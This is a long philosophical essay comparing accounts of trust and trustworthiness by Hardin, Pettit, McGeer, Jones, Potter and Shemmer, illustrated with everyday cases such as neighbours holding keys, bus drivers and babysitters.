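The best argument for Hardin's account is that people often have to deal with others whose only predictable motive is self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes this point before making its objection. A woman new to a town can't tell whether the mechanic is kind or conscientious, and he may be good at seeming both. But she can see that he owns the garage, that most of his customers live nearby, and that he would like her to come back. These facts are evidence that he has an interest in treating her honestly, and she can learn them before she has any evidence about his character.

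Unlike the thin account, this one can also support a theory of how to promote trustworthiness, because it identifies one kind of motive and the conditions that strengthen it. On the calculation above, the mechanic would have more reason to be honest if customers could notice false charges more easily, if they had reasons to stay with the same garage, or if one expensive job were split into several cheaper ones.

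But these conditions are often missing. Jones observes that people in modern cities move around more than people in small communities do, so relationships are shorter and reputations count for less. She argues that trustworthiness would probably be scarce there if it required encapsulated interests. She is more hopeful because she thinks that knowing someone is counting on you can sometimes be enough to move you, even if you will never see them again. In Baier's example of passengers asleep on a train, the strangers beside them usually have no future relationship to protect, but many would leave an unguarded bag alone even if nobody was watching. Hardin can allow that these strangers are trustworthy for some other reason if he is describing one common source of trustworthiness, but if he is defining it, he has to say that they are not trustworthy, which is hard to believe.

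Hardin's account belongs with the fittingness sense of "trustworthy" because it specifies what must be true of a trustee for trust in him to be correct. It also provides something close to the responsiveness sense, since a trustee who wants to keep a relationship has to notice what the other person expects of him and act on it. But his motive is his own stake in the relationship rather than the bare fact that she is counting on him. If that stake disappears while she is still counting on him, Hardin's account gives him no reason to come through for her, and he no longer qualifies as trustworthy under it.

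## Pettit: how an act of trust can give a reason to honour it

Hardin's trustee has his interest in the relationship before anyone gives him a key, so a trustor can only try to find out whether he has it. In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), Pettit argued that trusting someone can sometimes give him a new motive to do what he is trusted to do. Most people like others to think well of them, and a man who receives a key can usually see that its owner thinks well of him. If he wants to keep her good opinion, her trust gives him a reason to look after the key. Paul de Laat's *Trusting Virtual Trust* traces the article's title to Hegel's phrase "the cunning of reason".

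### From relying on a bus driver to trusting him

Pettit gets from reliance to trust by adding conditions. Many people in a town may be confident that the number 9 bus stops at the hospital. A visitor who takes it to an appointment there actively relies on the driver, because she acts on that confidence and will be late if she is wrong. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, adds that she must think the driver clearly more likely than not to stop there, though he need not know that she exists.

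Suppose the visitor doesn't know what the hospital looks like, so she asks the driver to tell her when they reach it. Her reliance on him is now manifest, since he knows about it and knows that she meant him to. But she may not be trusting him. Perhaps the company requires its drivers to announce the hospital, and she asked only to check that she was on the right bus. She trusts him, in Pettit's sense, only if she expects her reliance to give him an extra reason to call out her stop.

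On this definition, then, the trustor relies on the trustee to do something, makes sure he knows she is relying on him, and expects that knowledge to give him a further reason or motive to do it. Pettit thinks that in the clearest cases she will have used words like "I'm trusting you to".

An extra reason may not change what happens. A conscientious driver might have been certain to call out the stop anyway, and the visitor's request then adds to reasons that were already sufficient. Trust can also involve very little risk, if risk means the probability of a bad outcome. A woman may be almost certain that a friend won't betray her and still be trusting him, because she has left him free to betray her. Pettit notes that he disagrees with Hardin about this.

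The definition also lets Pettit explain how trust can be rational, which some people deny because they think it must be a leap beyond reason. On his view, trust differs from ordinary reliance in the effect that the trustor expects to have on the trustee. If it differed only in having worse grounds, nobody could trust rationally. But the trustor can have good grounds for expecting to have this effect. The visitor might know, for example, that the town's bus drivers are kind to strangers.

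### Loyalty, virtue and prudence

The simplest explanation for why her reliance would move the driver is that he already has a trait that makes him respond to people who count on him. Pettit lists three such traits and calls people who have them trustworthy. A loyal person comes through for friends, relatives or colleagues. A virtuous person doesn't like to let down anyone who depends on him. A prudent person sees that he and the trustor could both gain from long-term cooperation, and treats her reliance as an opportunity to build it.

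Someone with one of these traits need not have been planning to do what the trustor wants. A kind neighbour may not think of watering the new resident's plants until she tells him she is going away and is counting on him, but he is already disposed to respond when she does.

The economic historian Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, shows how strong a prudential reason to honour trust can be. The traders relied on agents in distant ports to sell goods for them. An agent could easily have kept some of the money, and a merchant hundreds of miles away would have struggled to prove it. According to Greif, the traders shared news about agents in their letters and would not hire an agent who had cheated any member of the group. A mechanic who cheats one customer may lose only that customer's business, but a dishonest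 agent stood to lose the business of every merchant in the network. A prudent agent could therefore value the future business that a consignment might lead to more than the goods themselves.

Prudence of this kind looks much like Hardin's encapsulated interest, and Trifonov had it for as long as the army's money lasted. It is a little odd to group it with loyalty and virtue, because most people would be pleased to learn that a neighbour thought them loyal, but less pleased if she thought them good at working out the benefits of future dealings. The difference matters because Pettit's other explanation of how trust works depends on what trustees want people to think of them.

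### How trust supplies a motive

Suppose the neighbour is not especially loyal, virtuous or prudent, but would like people to think he is. Pettit calls goods such as affection and respect attitude-dependent because they exist only in other people's attitudes, unlike a warm house, which is good for the neighbour whatever anyone thinks of him. Pettit agrees with Adam Smith that people want the good opinion of others for its own sake, not just for what it can get them, though he does not claim that they want it more than material goods.

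When the woman gives the neighbour her key, she shows that she takes him for an honest man. This is better evidence of her opinion than a compliment would be, because it puts her belongings at risk. He can see that she thinks well of him and that she will stop if he robs her. He might still decide that he wants her silver more than her respect, but the prospect of losing that respect gives him a reason not to rob her that he didn't have before.

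Pettit's argument has three premises. People generally want others to think well of them. A trustor shows a good opinion of the trustee, which he can keep by proving reliable and will lose by letting her down. And people commonly know both these things. Pettit concludes that a trustor can have good reason to expect her trust to help make the trustee reliable, even if she doesn't believe that he is loyal, virtuous or prudent. In 1995 Pettit called the disposition she appeals to "trust-responsiveness". The neighbour who has it may not yet be disposed to look after the key, but he is disposed to become so if she trusts him with it.

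Some invented figures show the difference this can make. Suppose a trustor gains 5 if the trustee honours her trust and loses 5 if he doesn't. If *p* is the chance that he honours it, her expected result is 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*). If her trust had no effect on him and *p* were 0.4, she could expect to lose 1, and would do better to keep her key. But if trusting him raises *p* to 0.7, she can expect to gain 2. By Pettit's standard, she would not have enough confidence in him even to rely on him at 0.4, but she does at 0.7. Pettit calls this "a sort of bootstraps operation", because she improves her odds by taking the risk. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether trust really has effects of this size.

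If she had more to lose, she would need a higher *p*, as the calculation about Gambetta showed. But someone who risks more also gives more convincing evidence of her good opinion. The neighbour might feel more honoured to receive the key to a house full of antiques than the key to a shed, but might also be more tempted to abuse her trust.

Witnesses strengthen the motive. If the woman hands over the key at a street party, the other guests learn that she thinks the neighbour honest. They may come to think so too, and each may realise that the others do. He then has a public reputation to lose as well as her good opinion. But people don't always want the good opinion of the person who trusts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone whom a murderer trusts to help hide the crime, and few people would want to live up to that trust.

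The mechanism would help explain why people trust others they know almost nothing about. As de Laat reports, one of Pettit's examples is a passenger who trusts a taxi driver to take the shortest route. It may also explain how trust gets started. The neighbour might look after the key the first time because he enjoys the woman's good opinion, and go on doing so for years because they have become friends. By then he is loyal to her, and she has the kind of evidence about him that she lacked when they met.

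Until then, however, her trust may not be fitting. Pettit says that someone who trusts for the sake of this effect treats the trustee as if he were trustworthy, "whether as a matter of fact" he is or not. She may be right to expect the neighbour to look after the key, and so justified in handing it over. But her act expresses the opinion that he is loyal, virtuous or prudent, which is false if he is none of these. On Pettit's usage in 1995, trust can therefore succeed, and the trustor can have good reason to expect this, without the trust being fitting.

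### Where trust pays no compliment

A man can be trust-responsive without being trustworthy, but only if people believe that some people are trustworthy. The woman's key is a compliment because people normally give keys to those they think honest. In a town where everyone thought everyone else a crook, the neighbour would not think she was complimenting his honesty. He would wonder whether she was stupid or what she wanted from him. This would be true even if the residents were all mistaken about each other, because their low opinion of each other is enough to remove the compliment and the motive it provides.

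How honest people in general seem to be also affects how much esteem a person can win by being honest. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, argue that we judge one another largely by comparison with what is normal. If most dog owners in a town clean up after their dogs, those who don't will attract a lot of disapproval. If hardly anyone tidies the pavement outside their own fence, a householder who does will stand out. By the same reasoning, a neighbour who returns a key in an honest street earns little admiration, but would lose a lot of esteem by stealing. In a less honest street, he would have less to lose and more to gain. He has a motive to honour the trust in either street, provided the residents still think that some people are honest.

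The last section of the 1995 article is about institutions, which can also remove the compliment. For example, cameras might film every door in a block of flats, and the owners might dismiss any caretaker who enters a flat without permission. A resident who gives the caretaker a key then shows very little about what she thinks of him, since she would give it to anybody who worked under those cameras. If he never misuses it, nobody will conclude that he is honest. He may be perfectly reliable, but the owners now depend on the cameras. If the cameras break down, the owners may find that his wish for the residents' good opinion has weakened because he had no chance to earn it.

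But the caretaker can hardly win the residents' good opinion if they never find out how he behaved, and Brennan and Pettit point out that people can reward and punish each other just by being there and noticing. He needs some freedom to misbehave and a fair chance that people will learn whether he did. Penalties are compatible with this if they leave enough temptation for honesty to be worth admiring. Where a single theft would be disastrous, strict supervision may be worth having even if it leaves no room for trust.

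### People who have met only online

In 2004 Pettit argued that trusting someone is no compliment when the two people know each other only through the Internet. He accepted that they could sensibly rely on each other, for instance to turn up at an agreed meeting place. But he doubted that they could rationally trust each other, because they lack the evidence that people normally use to judge character. We normally judge people by their faces and gestures, by how they get on with others we already know, and by how they have behaved in the past. Pettit calls these the evidence of face, frame and file. An unknown correspondent has no visible face, and anyone who vouches for him may be equally unknown. We cannot keep a reliable file on him either, because he can change his address or imitate somebody else's. Pettit compares him to a man wearing the ring of Gyges, which in Plato's story makes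 its wearer invisible.

If a woman cannot tell whether such a man is honest, she cannot rationally base her trust on a belief that he is. She cannot rely on his desire for esteem either. He may want esteem as much as anyone else does, but her trust doesn't offer him any, because he knows that she has no way of judging his character. If she sends him her savings, he cannot take this as a sign that she has found him honest, and will think her a fool or suspect a trick.

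Victoria McGeer, in *Developing Trust on the Internet*, replies that people who want to trust others online face distinctive challenges, but that these are not unique to the Internet and so don't show that trusting there is irrational. She thinks people whose capacity for trust is immature are most at risk.

De Laat objects that people do trust strangers online. In May 2005 he found buyers on the auction site eBay about to spend $7,700 on a Steinway piano and $21,000 on a Gibson guitar, though buyers there usually had to pay before the seller sent anything. In the 1980s, parents on an early online forum told strangers about their children's illnesses, including a seven-year-old's leukaemia, and received sympathy and medical advice. De Laat explains such cases with Pettit's own ideas. Social cues and reputations provide some evidence that a stranger is trustworthy, and traders want esteem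 as fair dealers because it adds to their reputations.

These examples show that people take large risks with strangers, which is what de Laat means here by trust. Pettit's definition requires more. A guitar buyer may rely on the seller's wish to protect his ratings without expecting her reliance to make any difference. But ratings weaken Pettit's argument, because they are a kind of file. A seller who changes his name loses his good ratings along with his bad ones, so an honest seller has a reason to keep his name. Once buyers have evidence like this and sellers know it, a large payment in advance can again express a good opinion of the seller.

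Pettit left some room for this. He set aside the question whether people can trust each other's online personas, and allowed that an agony aunt who gives advice under an assumed identity might earn trust over time. A long-established eBay account seems to fall between a persona and a person. He also warned that online contact might not always lack faces, mutual acquaintances and lasting identities. His argument is strongest against trusting a correspondent who has no history.

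### Trust as a tactic

Even between neighbours, the mechanism seems to work only if people don't examine each other's motives too closely. Suppose the neighbour realises that the woman gave him her key because she thinks he is vain and expects a little flattery to keep him honest. Giving him the key then doesn't show that she thinks him honest, so he has no such opinion to lose. Trustees could lose everyone else's esteem too. If people thought that trustees came through only to win esteem, they would not admire them for it. Brennan and Pettit quote Jon Elster's remark that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress".

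Pettit replies that people do not usually reason in this way. Psychologists have found a strong tendency, called the fundamental attribution error, to explain what others do by their lasting character even when their situation would explain it just as well. People who see the neighbour return the key will therefore tend to conclude that he is honest, even if they know how often they themselves act to win approval. Pettit thinks that people make the same mistake about trustors, and assume that the woman gave the neighbour her key because she thought he was honest.

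This may explain why the whole practice doesn't collapse, but it is less helpful once a particular trustee has discovered a particular trustor's real reasons. If the neighbour overhears the woman telling her sister that he is a crook who will do anything for praise, he doesn't need to guess why she trusted him. The reply also makes trust-responsiveness depend on a widespread mistake. Pettit can accept this, since he thinks the mistake is too deep-rooted to disappear, but he would have to give up some of the esteem mechanism if people became better at explaining each other's behaviour.

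Brennan and Pettit have other replies that depend less on error. They point out that a pianist who is obviously trying to impress people may still do so by playing well, whereas a man who is obviously trying to look honest gives little evidence that he is. Trust in someone's skill may therefore survive knowing that she wants to impress. De Laat suggests that a professional who wants esteem will respond to a client's trust by taking as much care as she can. A patient might know that his surgeon has this motive and still think just as highly of her surgery.

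Brennan and Pettit also argue that a desire for esteem can control what people do without being the reason they have in mind. They call this the "virtual" pursuit of esteem. A man may return keys out of habit or kindness without thinking about his reputation, but he would soon think about it if his neighbours stopped respecting him. He really is kind on ordinary days, so people who admire his kindness are not mistaken.

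The woman may similarly give her neighbour the key because she thinks well of him, even though she would have kept it if she had believed that he didn't care what she thought. Her compliment is then sincere. But she cannot form a good opinion of him in order to influence him. Brennan and Pettit observe that esteem is an involuntary response to how someone seems, so nobody can decide to give it in return for good behaviour, and anyone who openly offers to do so will look insincere. The objection therefore works against a trustor who privately despises the trustee and gets found out, but it is much weaker against one who thinks fairly well of him and hopes that being trusted will lead him to prove reliable.

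### From wanting esteem to responding to a reason

In a note to the 2004 paper, Pettit credits McGeer with persuading him that a trustor may act on hope rather than belief. The two later developed a different account of what trust does in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). They treat responsiveness to trust as a capacity to recognise someone's manifest reliance as a reason for acting, and to act on that reason. People have this capacity to different degrees, and they may exercise it better with encouragement. McGeer and Pettit argue that we can strengthen the capacity we are relying on by trusting someone to use it.

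Suppose that a tennis club makes a rather disorganised young man its treasurer. The members can tell him that they think he is capable of being careful with money and that they are counting on him, without pretending that he is careful already. Knowing this may help him keep the accounts properly in his first month, when he might otherwise have put them off, and after a year of practice he may no longer need to hear it. This resembles what philosophers call therapeutic trust. The objection about tactics has less force here, since the young man can know exactly what the members are hoping for without feeling deceived.

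Here "trust-responsive" describes someone who can treat another person's reliance as a reason, whether or not esteem helps him to do so. Earlier it described someone who wants people to think well of him.

The two senses of responsiveness differ when nobody else would know whether the trust was honoured. Suppose a dying woman asks her neighbour to burn a box of letters without reading them, and nobody else knows that the letters exist. Once she is dead, he cannot lose her good opinion or anyone else's by reading them. If he was responsive only in the 1995 sense, he has no motive to leave them unread, unless he cares about what she would have thought. In the later sense, a responsive neighbour still has the reason she gave him by counting on him.

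In 1995 Pettit used responsiveness to explain how trust could succeed with people who were not trustworthy. In the later theory, as in Jones's, responsiveness explains what trustworthy people are like. On this view, the woman's trust in a neighbour who burns the letters unread is fitting because he responds to her reliance.

### Trust that the trustee doesn't know about

Neither version deals easily with trust that the trusted person doesn't know about. Suppose a student keeps her diary on an open shelf in a shared flat and trusts her flatmate not to read it. He doesn't know that the notebook is a diary or that she is counting on him, so her reliance cannot give him a motive for leaving it alone. Telling him that she trusts him not to read it might even make matters worse, because he could reasonably infer that she had thought he might.

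According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, it is uncontroversial that trust can be unconscious or tacit. If the student has never asked herself whether her flatmate would read the diary, she is hardly expecting him to see her reliance as an extra reason not to read it, so her trust does not meet Pettit's third clause or his second.

Because Pettit uses "trust" in a deliberately strict sense, he can say that the student is only relying on her flatmate. But Baier's test counts against this answer. If the student comes home and finds her flatmate reading the diary, she will probably feel betrayed, but she would not feel betrayed if damp had ruined it.

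A better reply is that people's reliance on each other can be obvious even if no one has announced it. Flatmates know that they count on each other to leave private papers alone, and each knows that the others know it. If the young man opens the notebook and sees what it is, he can work out that its owner is counting on him and close it again. A passenger who notices that the woman beside him has fallen asleep can reason the same way about her handbag.

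This still leaves out a flatmate who never touches the diary because other people's belongings don't interest him. The diary is safe with him, and it seems fitting for the student to trust him with it, although her reliance hasn't affected him. A defender of the responsiveness sense could say that he is trustworthy if he would respond to her reliance once he learned of it. That may well be true, but the diary is safe because he has no interest in it.

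## Jones: treating "she is counting on me" as a reason

Karen Jones can give this answer about the flatmate who ignores the diary because she defines trustworthiness by what someone would do if another person were counting on them, even if nobody ever is. She reached this definition by revising her earlier theory, in which good will also mattered.

### Why Jones gave up good will

In 1996 Jones defined trust as optimism about another person's good will and competence in some domain, together with the expectation that the person will be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". Cogley discusses this phrase in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*.

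The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that good will alone could not explain why people sometimes object to being trusted. If an acquaintance tells a woman that he is trusting her to feed his snakes all summer, she minds that he is counting on her, but is unlikely to mind his high opinion of her good will. Being trustworthy also takes more than noticing that someone is counting on you. Cogley quotes Jones's observation that we would not trust a person who always took our reliance into account but reliably found other things more important.

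Jones describes trust as involving optimism rather than belief because trust affects how people interpret each other. Because Othello trusts Iago, he misses signs of treachery that would be obvious to anyone less biased. Cogley replies that beliefs can have this effect too. People who believe someone is likeable tend to see other good qualities in him, which psychologists call the halo effect. Cogley also objects that Jones's account would count us as trusting people when we merely hope they will come through. His first revision of her account replaces optimism with belief but keeps the expectation about what will motivate the trustee.

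Jones herself came to think that good will was the weak part of the theory. If it means friendly feelings, the requirement is too strict, since a doctor can be trustworthy without liking her patients. So in 1996 she had let good will include benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she complains that such a broad notion tells us only that the trustee has some positive motive, which may have nothing to do with the trustor. Requiring only that the trustee has no ill will doesn't help much either. Jones describes a bad morning on which she snarls at the whole world but still comes through for some of the people counting on her, "even if not with a smile".

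She therefore dropped good will and built her account of trustworthiness on the other half of the 1996 definition.

### What people need the concept for

Philosophers have usually tested theories of trust against intuitions about cases, such as whether someone who depends on another person's fear trusts that person. Jones thinks this method has failed to produce agreement because people's intuitions differ and nobody has explained which ones to take seriously. She suggests starting instead by asking why people need the concepts of trust and trustworthiness when they already have those of reliance and reliability.

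Her answer begins with three facts about human beings: we are finite, social and reflective. Because we are finite, there is much we can't do alone. Because we are social, other people can help us do it, but they are also one of the main dangers we face. And because we are reflective, we can deal with this danger in ways that would not work on anything else.

A river may flood the new resident's house, and she may build an embankment to stop it, but the river cannot anticipate what she will do or control itself. Animals can do both. A dog can tell that another dog is about to attack, submit or play, and behave accordingly. People can also think about what others are assuming. The neighbour can realise that the woman has planned her holiday on the assumption that he will water her plants, and can take this into account when he decides what to do.

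Even this does not always involve trust. Jones gives the example of share traders. A trader may think that everyone expects everyone else to sell, and then decide whether to sell or wait for prices to recover. The traders all know that their profits depend on one another's choices, but none expects the others to do anything about his dependence on them.

The woman can go further than the traders. She knows that her neighbour can recognise her dependence on him and respond to it, so she can plan on his doing so, and he can realise that she is. Jones adds that he may respond to this further reliance even if he would not have responded to her dependence alone. For example, he might ignore her overflowing bins if he thought she had forgotten them, but put them out if he knew she expected him to notice and help.

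The concept of reliability is useful for rivers, dogs and traders alike. Jones thinks that we need the concepts of trust and trustworthiness for cases in which one person counts on another to respond to that dependence, partly so that we can encourage people to respond in this way. Parents point out to a child that others are counting on her, hoping that she will learn to live up to it. Jones compares trustworthiness in this respect with masculinity and femininity. People who accept these ideas often conform to them, and so help to bring about the patterns the ideas describe.

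This is a good argument that people need a concept of responsiveness to dependence, but it does not show that "trustworthy" is always the word for it. Jones admits that an argument of this kind could show that our existing concepts are badly suited to the job and need replacing. She thinks ours are roughly right, because her account can explain what is attractive about most of its rivals. But as a defender of the thin account would point out, people also need a word for anyone who can safely be left with a key, and they are likely to use "trustworthy". So the word may have two meanings, one for each concept, and the argument from purpose does not rule this out.

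### The definition

Jones calls her central notion "basic trustworthiness". B is trustworthy with respect to A in domain D if and only if B is competent in D and, if A were counting on B in D, B would treat this as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on her to do. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains each part of the definition, which Jones also defended in a 2012 article.

The requirement of competence excludes a devoted neighbour who loses keys. It also requires some social skill, because B has to recognise when A is counting on her and roughly what for. Some people become meddlesome because they think others are counting on them when they aren't, while some don't notice and are surprised to learn that anyone expected anything of them. Jones thinks this is why it can be hard to be trustworthy toward someone from a very different culture, even for a person who would gladly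 respond if she knew when and how.

Jones prefers to speak of a domain rather than a single action because she thinks even basic trustworthiness has some breadth. A man who guarded the woman's key perfectly but ignored water running out from under her front door would be a poor choice of keyholder.

The words "were A to count on her" make trustworthiness a disposition, which a person can have without ever needing to use it. Jones applies this to Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by his walk. She thinks he was probably trustworthy about the time, because he was an obliging man and would have cared that they were counting on him. But his walks didn't express this trustworthiness while he didn't know they were relying on him.

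A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, but it need not override everything else. If the neighbour fails to let the plumber in because he is driving his injured son to hospital, he has an excuse and the woman can still think him trustworthy, but she can't if he stayed in bed. Some cases in between will be disputed, and an untrustworthy man may pretend that something more urgent came up. Jones accepts this vagueness because she thinks judgements of trustworthiness really are controversial.

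B also does not have to think the words "A is counting on me". She might think that she would be letting A down, or that this is what she always does. Baier did not count reliance on mere habit as trust. Jones replies that people can have habits of trustworthiness, and may need to remember that others are counting on them only when something tempts them to break the habit.

The definition concerns what B treats as a reason, and B may be mistaken. A getaway driver may treat the fact that the robber is counting on her as a reason to wait outside the bank when it is no reason at all. Jones thinks someone's reliance is sometimes a reason and sometimes not, depending on who is counting on whom, and for what.

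A swindler's victim can therefore be trustworthy for the swindler. Cogley imagines Bernard Madoff telling an investor that a deal will collapse without her money. Madoff may well expect her to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed if she refused. Cogley concludes that a trustor must also believe he is entitled to the other person's good will. This is a serious objection to the 1996 definition of trust, but a weaker one to the definition of trustworthiness. We can say that the investor is someone people can count on and that Madoff is exploiting this. But Jones still thinks trust is an expectation that the other person will be moved by being counted on, so she needs some other way to explain why Madoff isn't trusting the investor.

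### Good will, conscientiousness and fear

When one person treats another's reliance as a reason, some fact about him usually explains why. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* calls such facts "background reason-enabling conditions". A condition enables a reason if people in that condition tend to notice the reason and give it weight in deciding what to do. Compassion, for example, enables the reason "she needs my help". A compassionate man may help a stranger he would have ignored had he been less compassionate, but his reason for helping is that she needs it. Jones says it would slander virtuous people to suppose they act with an eye on their own virtue.

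Different conditions can enable the same reason. In an example Jones adapts from Michael Bratman, members of a college admissions committee agree to favour applicants whose relatives attended the college. One member cares about donations, another thinks the college has made an implicit promise to its alumni, and a third only wants the committee to have a shared basis for its decisions. Other conditions prevent a consideration from counting as a reason. For example, an official who distributes famine relief should set aside the fact that an applicant is her daughter.

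This lets Jones explain why philosophers have attributed such different motives to trustworthy people. The neighbour may treat the woman's reliance as a reason out of friendship, and a doctor may treat a patient's reliance as a reason out of conscientiousness. Jones thinks that responding this way is part of being a good friend or a conscientious doctor.

Jones distinguishes responding to someone's reliance from acting out of fear, though the two may seem to work in the same way. The test is to leave the fear in place, remove the threat, and see whether the other person's reliance still has any effect. A frightened man who obeys a bully fails because only the prospect of punishment moved him. A conscientious doctor passes because she would still treat her patient properly if she knew that nobody could ever complain.

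People can still fear a bully who they know will do nothing to them today, and this remaining fear does not make his reliance matter to them. This answers a critic who might say that removing the threat also removes the fear, making the test no fairer than judging friendship by what people do once they have stopped being friends. Jones reaches the same conclusion about anger, hatred, indifference and, as her discussion of Trifonov showed, self-interest. She allows for mixed cases, such as a son who responds to the expectations of a stern father he reveres.

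Jones thinks the desire for esteem, which Pettit appealed to in 1995, connects a person only loosely to what others are counting on him to do. It may still help indirectly. People tend to like those who seem to like them, and a man who likes someone will often treat her reliance on him as a reason to act. But this amiability soon fades if he suspects she is exploiting it.

Jones can also explain why good will seemed so important. Anyone who responds to another person's dependence shows that person some good will by doing so. She thinks the mistake was to look for a separate feeling behind the response.

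### Letting other people know

The woman gains little from living next door to a trustworthy man if she can't tell he is trustworthy. Jones therefore distinguishes basic trustworthiness from "rich" trustworthiness, which also requires a person to signal reliably what others can count on him for.

Sometimes the trustworthy person is not to blame when others fail to see that they can trust him. If stereotypes about former prisoners stop the woman from trusting her reformed neighbour, Jones would say this is a form of disrespect to him. In other cases he may have done too little to show what he is like. He can't do this just by saying "Trust me", because, as Baier pointed out, people either trust the speaker already or want to know why they should. Jones thinks the trustworthy person has to do something that shows how he would behave if others counted on him. The neighbour might tell the woman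 that she has left a window open, or bring round a parcel that arrived while she was out.

To do this well, he must know his own abilities. If he offers to look after her orchids when he has killed every plant he ever owned, he is sending a false signal, even if he means it sincerely. He also needs to know what other people will take as a signal. Jones points out that social conventions make us send signals all the time, whether we want to or not. If a man on a train is wearing a paramedic's uniform, the other passengers will expect him to help when someone collapses. If the uniform is a costume for a fancy-dress party, he should tell them at once. Other people can help with both skills. Professional boards assess and certify competence, and friends can point out limitations we have failed to notice.

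Rich trustworthiness also helps Jones deal with uninvited trust. Hawley did not want her partner to make cooking dinner a matter of trust. On the basic definition, she is not trustworthy about dinner if she would not treat his reliance as a compelling reason to cook, and that sounds like a criticism she doesn't deserve. But Jones says that richly trustworthy people tell the trustor when his trust is misplaced, so that he can withdraw it. If Hawley tells her partner not to count on her for dinner, she has treated him as a trustworthy person should.

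This does not tell us which expectations she may refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hawley's complaint that theories like Jones's don't explain when it is appropriate to expect something of a trustee. A thesis from the Australian National University that shares its title with Jones's draft, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, suggests an answer. It holds that trustworthy people act on the expectations that properly belong to a relationship, and that they can reduce the risk others take in trusting them by signalling the limits of their trustworthiness. On this view, a patient may expect his doctor to keep his secrets but not to lend him money, even if he is counting on the loan.

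Jones thinks we can also make people more trustworthy. One way is to encourage the background conditions that enable the right reason, for example by designing institutions that make their staff conscientious. Another is to remove some of the considerations that compete with it. She believes most people are "almost trustworthy" in many domains, because they see another person's dependence as a reason but don't give it enough weight. The second way can therefore work without improving anyone's character. A neighbour who wouldn't wait in for the plumber on Tuesday, because he would lose a day's pay, might gladly do it on Saturday.

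### Is trustworthiness a virtue?

In *How can I be trusted?*, Potter (2002) gives a different account of what trustworthy people have in common. She treats trustworthiness as a virtue, and thinks trust is as much about taking responsibility as about taking risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she models her account on Aristotle. A fully trustworthy person can be counted on, because of her character, to take care of what others entrust to her, neither too much nor too little. Like Jones's richly trustworthy person, she gives others signs that they can trust her.

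Jones denies that even rich trustworthiness is a virtue, but she rejects two common arguments for that conclusion. The first is that trustworthiness can serve bad ends, and she replies that courage can too. The second is that we may sometimes have to betray those who trust us. She replies that a spy among the commanders of a genocidal army might still claim to be an honest person, though she has to lie to them and may even cultivate a reputation for honesty so that they will believe her.

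Competence creates a more serious difficulty. People who can't tell honesty from rudeness have not fully acquired the virtue of honesty. But a man who can't mend a boiler is not a worse person for it, even though he isn't trustworthy with boilers. One might answer that he is trustworthy in a wider sense if he knows his limits and tells people about them. Jones thinks this answer has some force, so she does not base her argument on competence.

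Her main argument uses the spy example again. It makes no sense to say that honesty can require someone to lie, although justice can. But trustworthiness can require someone to let down a person who is counting on her. The liberation army is counting on the spy to help stop the genocide, and the commanders are counting on her to help carry it out, so she can be trustworthy for one side only by being untrustworthy for the other. Benevolent people also face conflicts, such as when two people need help and there is only enough for one. More resources would solve that problem, but nothing would enable the spy to do what both sides are counting on her to do.

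Jones thinks that loyalty, though it may seem to have the same defect, can avoid it if loyalty means honoring one's commitments. A spy who has abandoned her commitment to the army can no longer be disloyal to it, but she cannot end her commanders' reliance on her in the same way, because that reliance depends on what they expect of her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument slightly differently. If trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nothing can require us to exhibit a vice. The entry suggests Potter could say that the spy disappoints the commanders' trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in a specific relationship, not in her character. According to the entry's notes, Karen Frost-Arnold holds that the virtue of trustworthiness sometimes requires betrayal.

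These replies seem to answer the encyclopedia's version of the argument, since betraying mass murderers is hardly evidence of a bad character, but they do less against Jones's point about the reason that moves trustworthy people. A defender of Potter could say that a virtuous person gives someone's reliance only the weight it deserves, and that the commanders' reliance deserves none. But then the spy needs a sense of justice to judge whose reliance matters, and responsiveness to reliance is only part of the virtue. Jones makes the related complaint that Potter's full trustworthiness, which requires a commitment to egalitarian values, describes someone who would be trustworthy for people who share those values.

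Jones adds that we value trustworthiness partly because it isn't a virtue. We sometimes count on others to do things that fall short of perfect virtue, and we want them to do them anyway. A man who has complained unfairly about his sister-in-law to a friend is counting on the friend to keep quiet, and would be dismayed to find the friend considering whether she deserved to know.

### When the instructions run out

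A person who finds someone's reliance compelling may still not know how to respond to it. Shemmer (2025) begins *The difficult choices of trustworthy people* with a babysitter who has agreed to look after her friends' baby for two hours and has told them that she must then catch a train to an important meeting. The parents don't come back in time, and she can't reach them. She could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour she hardly knows, or take the baby with her to London.

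Baier had already noticed that trust gives the trustee discretion, but Shemmer thinks no existing theory adequately explains how a trustworthy person should use it. He makes this point about Paul Faulkner's view that trustworthy people respond to the fact that someone is trusting them, and it applies equally to Jones's. The parents could not have prevented the problem by giving better instructions, because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. A general rule wouldn't prevent it either. Someone who tells a friend to bring a parcel back if she can't deliver it may regret the instruction if a stranger has attached a time bomb to the parcel.

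Shemmer rejects four principles that might guide the trustee. The first is that she may do as she likes once she can't complete the task. Suppose Limor, in Tokyo, asks Deedee, in Jerusalem, to take an expensive bouquet to Samir, and Deedee learns on the way that Samir has died. If she throws the flowers away and goes to the cinema, Limor will surely think this untrustworthy. The trustee also shouldn't always do as much of the task as possible. An employee whose boss wants pastries for four important guests may do better to buy none than to buy the last three in the shop and offend somebody. Morality is not the right guide either, because a gangster who can't carry out a murder does not become trustworthy to his boss by reporting the plan to the police.

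The last principle Shemmer rejects is to do whatever is best for the trustor. Limor is ill and asks for yoghurt with 3% fat, but the shop has only fat-free and 5%. Deedee knows that Limor dislikes fat-free yoghurt but buys it anyway, because she thinks it is better for Limor's health. Shemmer thinks this is untrustworthy even if Deedee is right. The case supports Jones's decision to drop good will from her account. Deedee has plenty of good will, but she responds to what would be good for Limor rather than to what Limor is counting on her to do.

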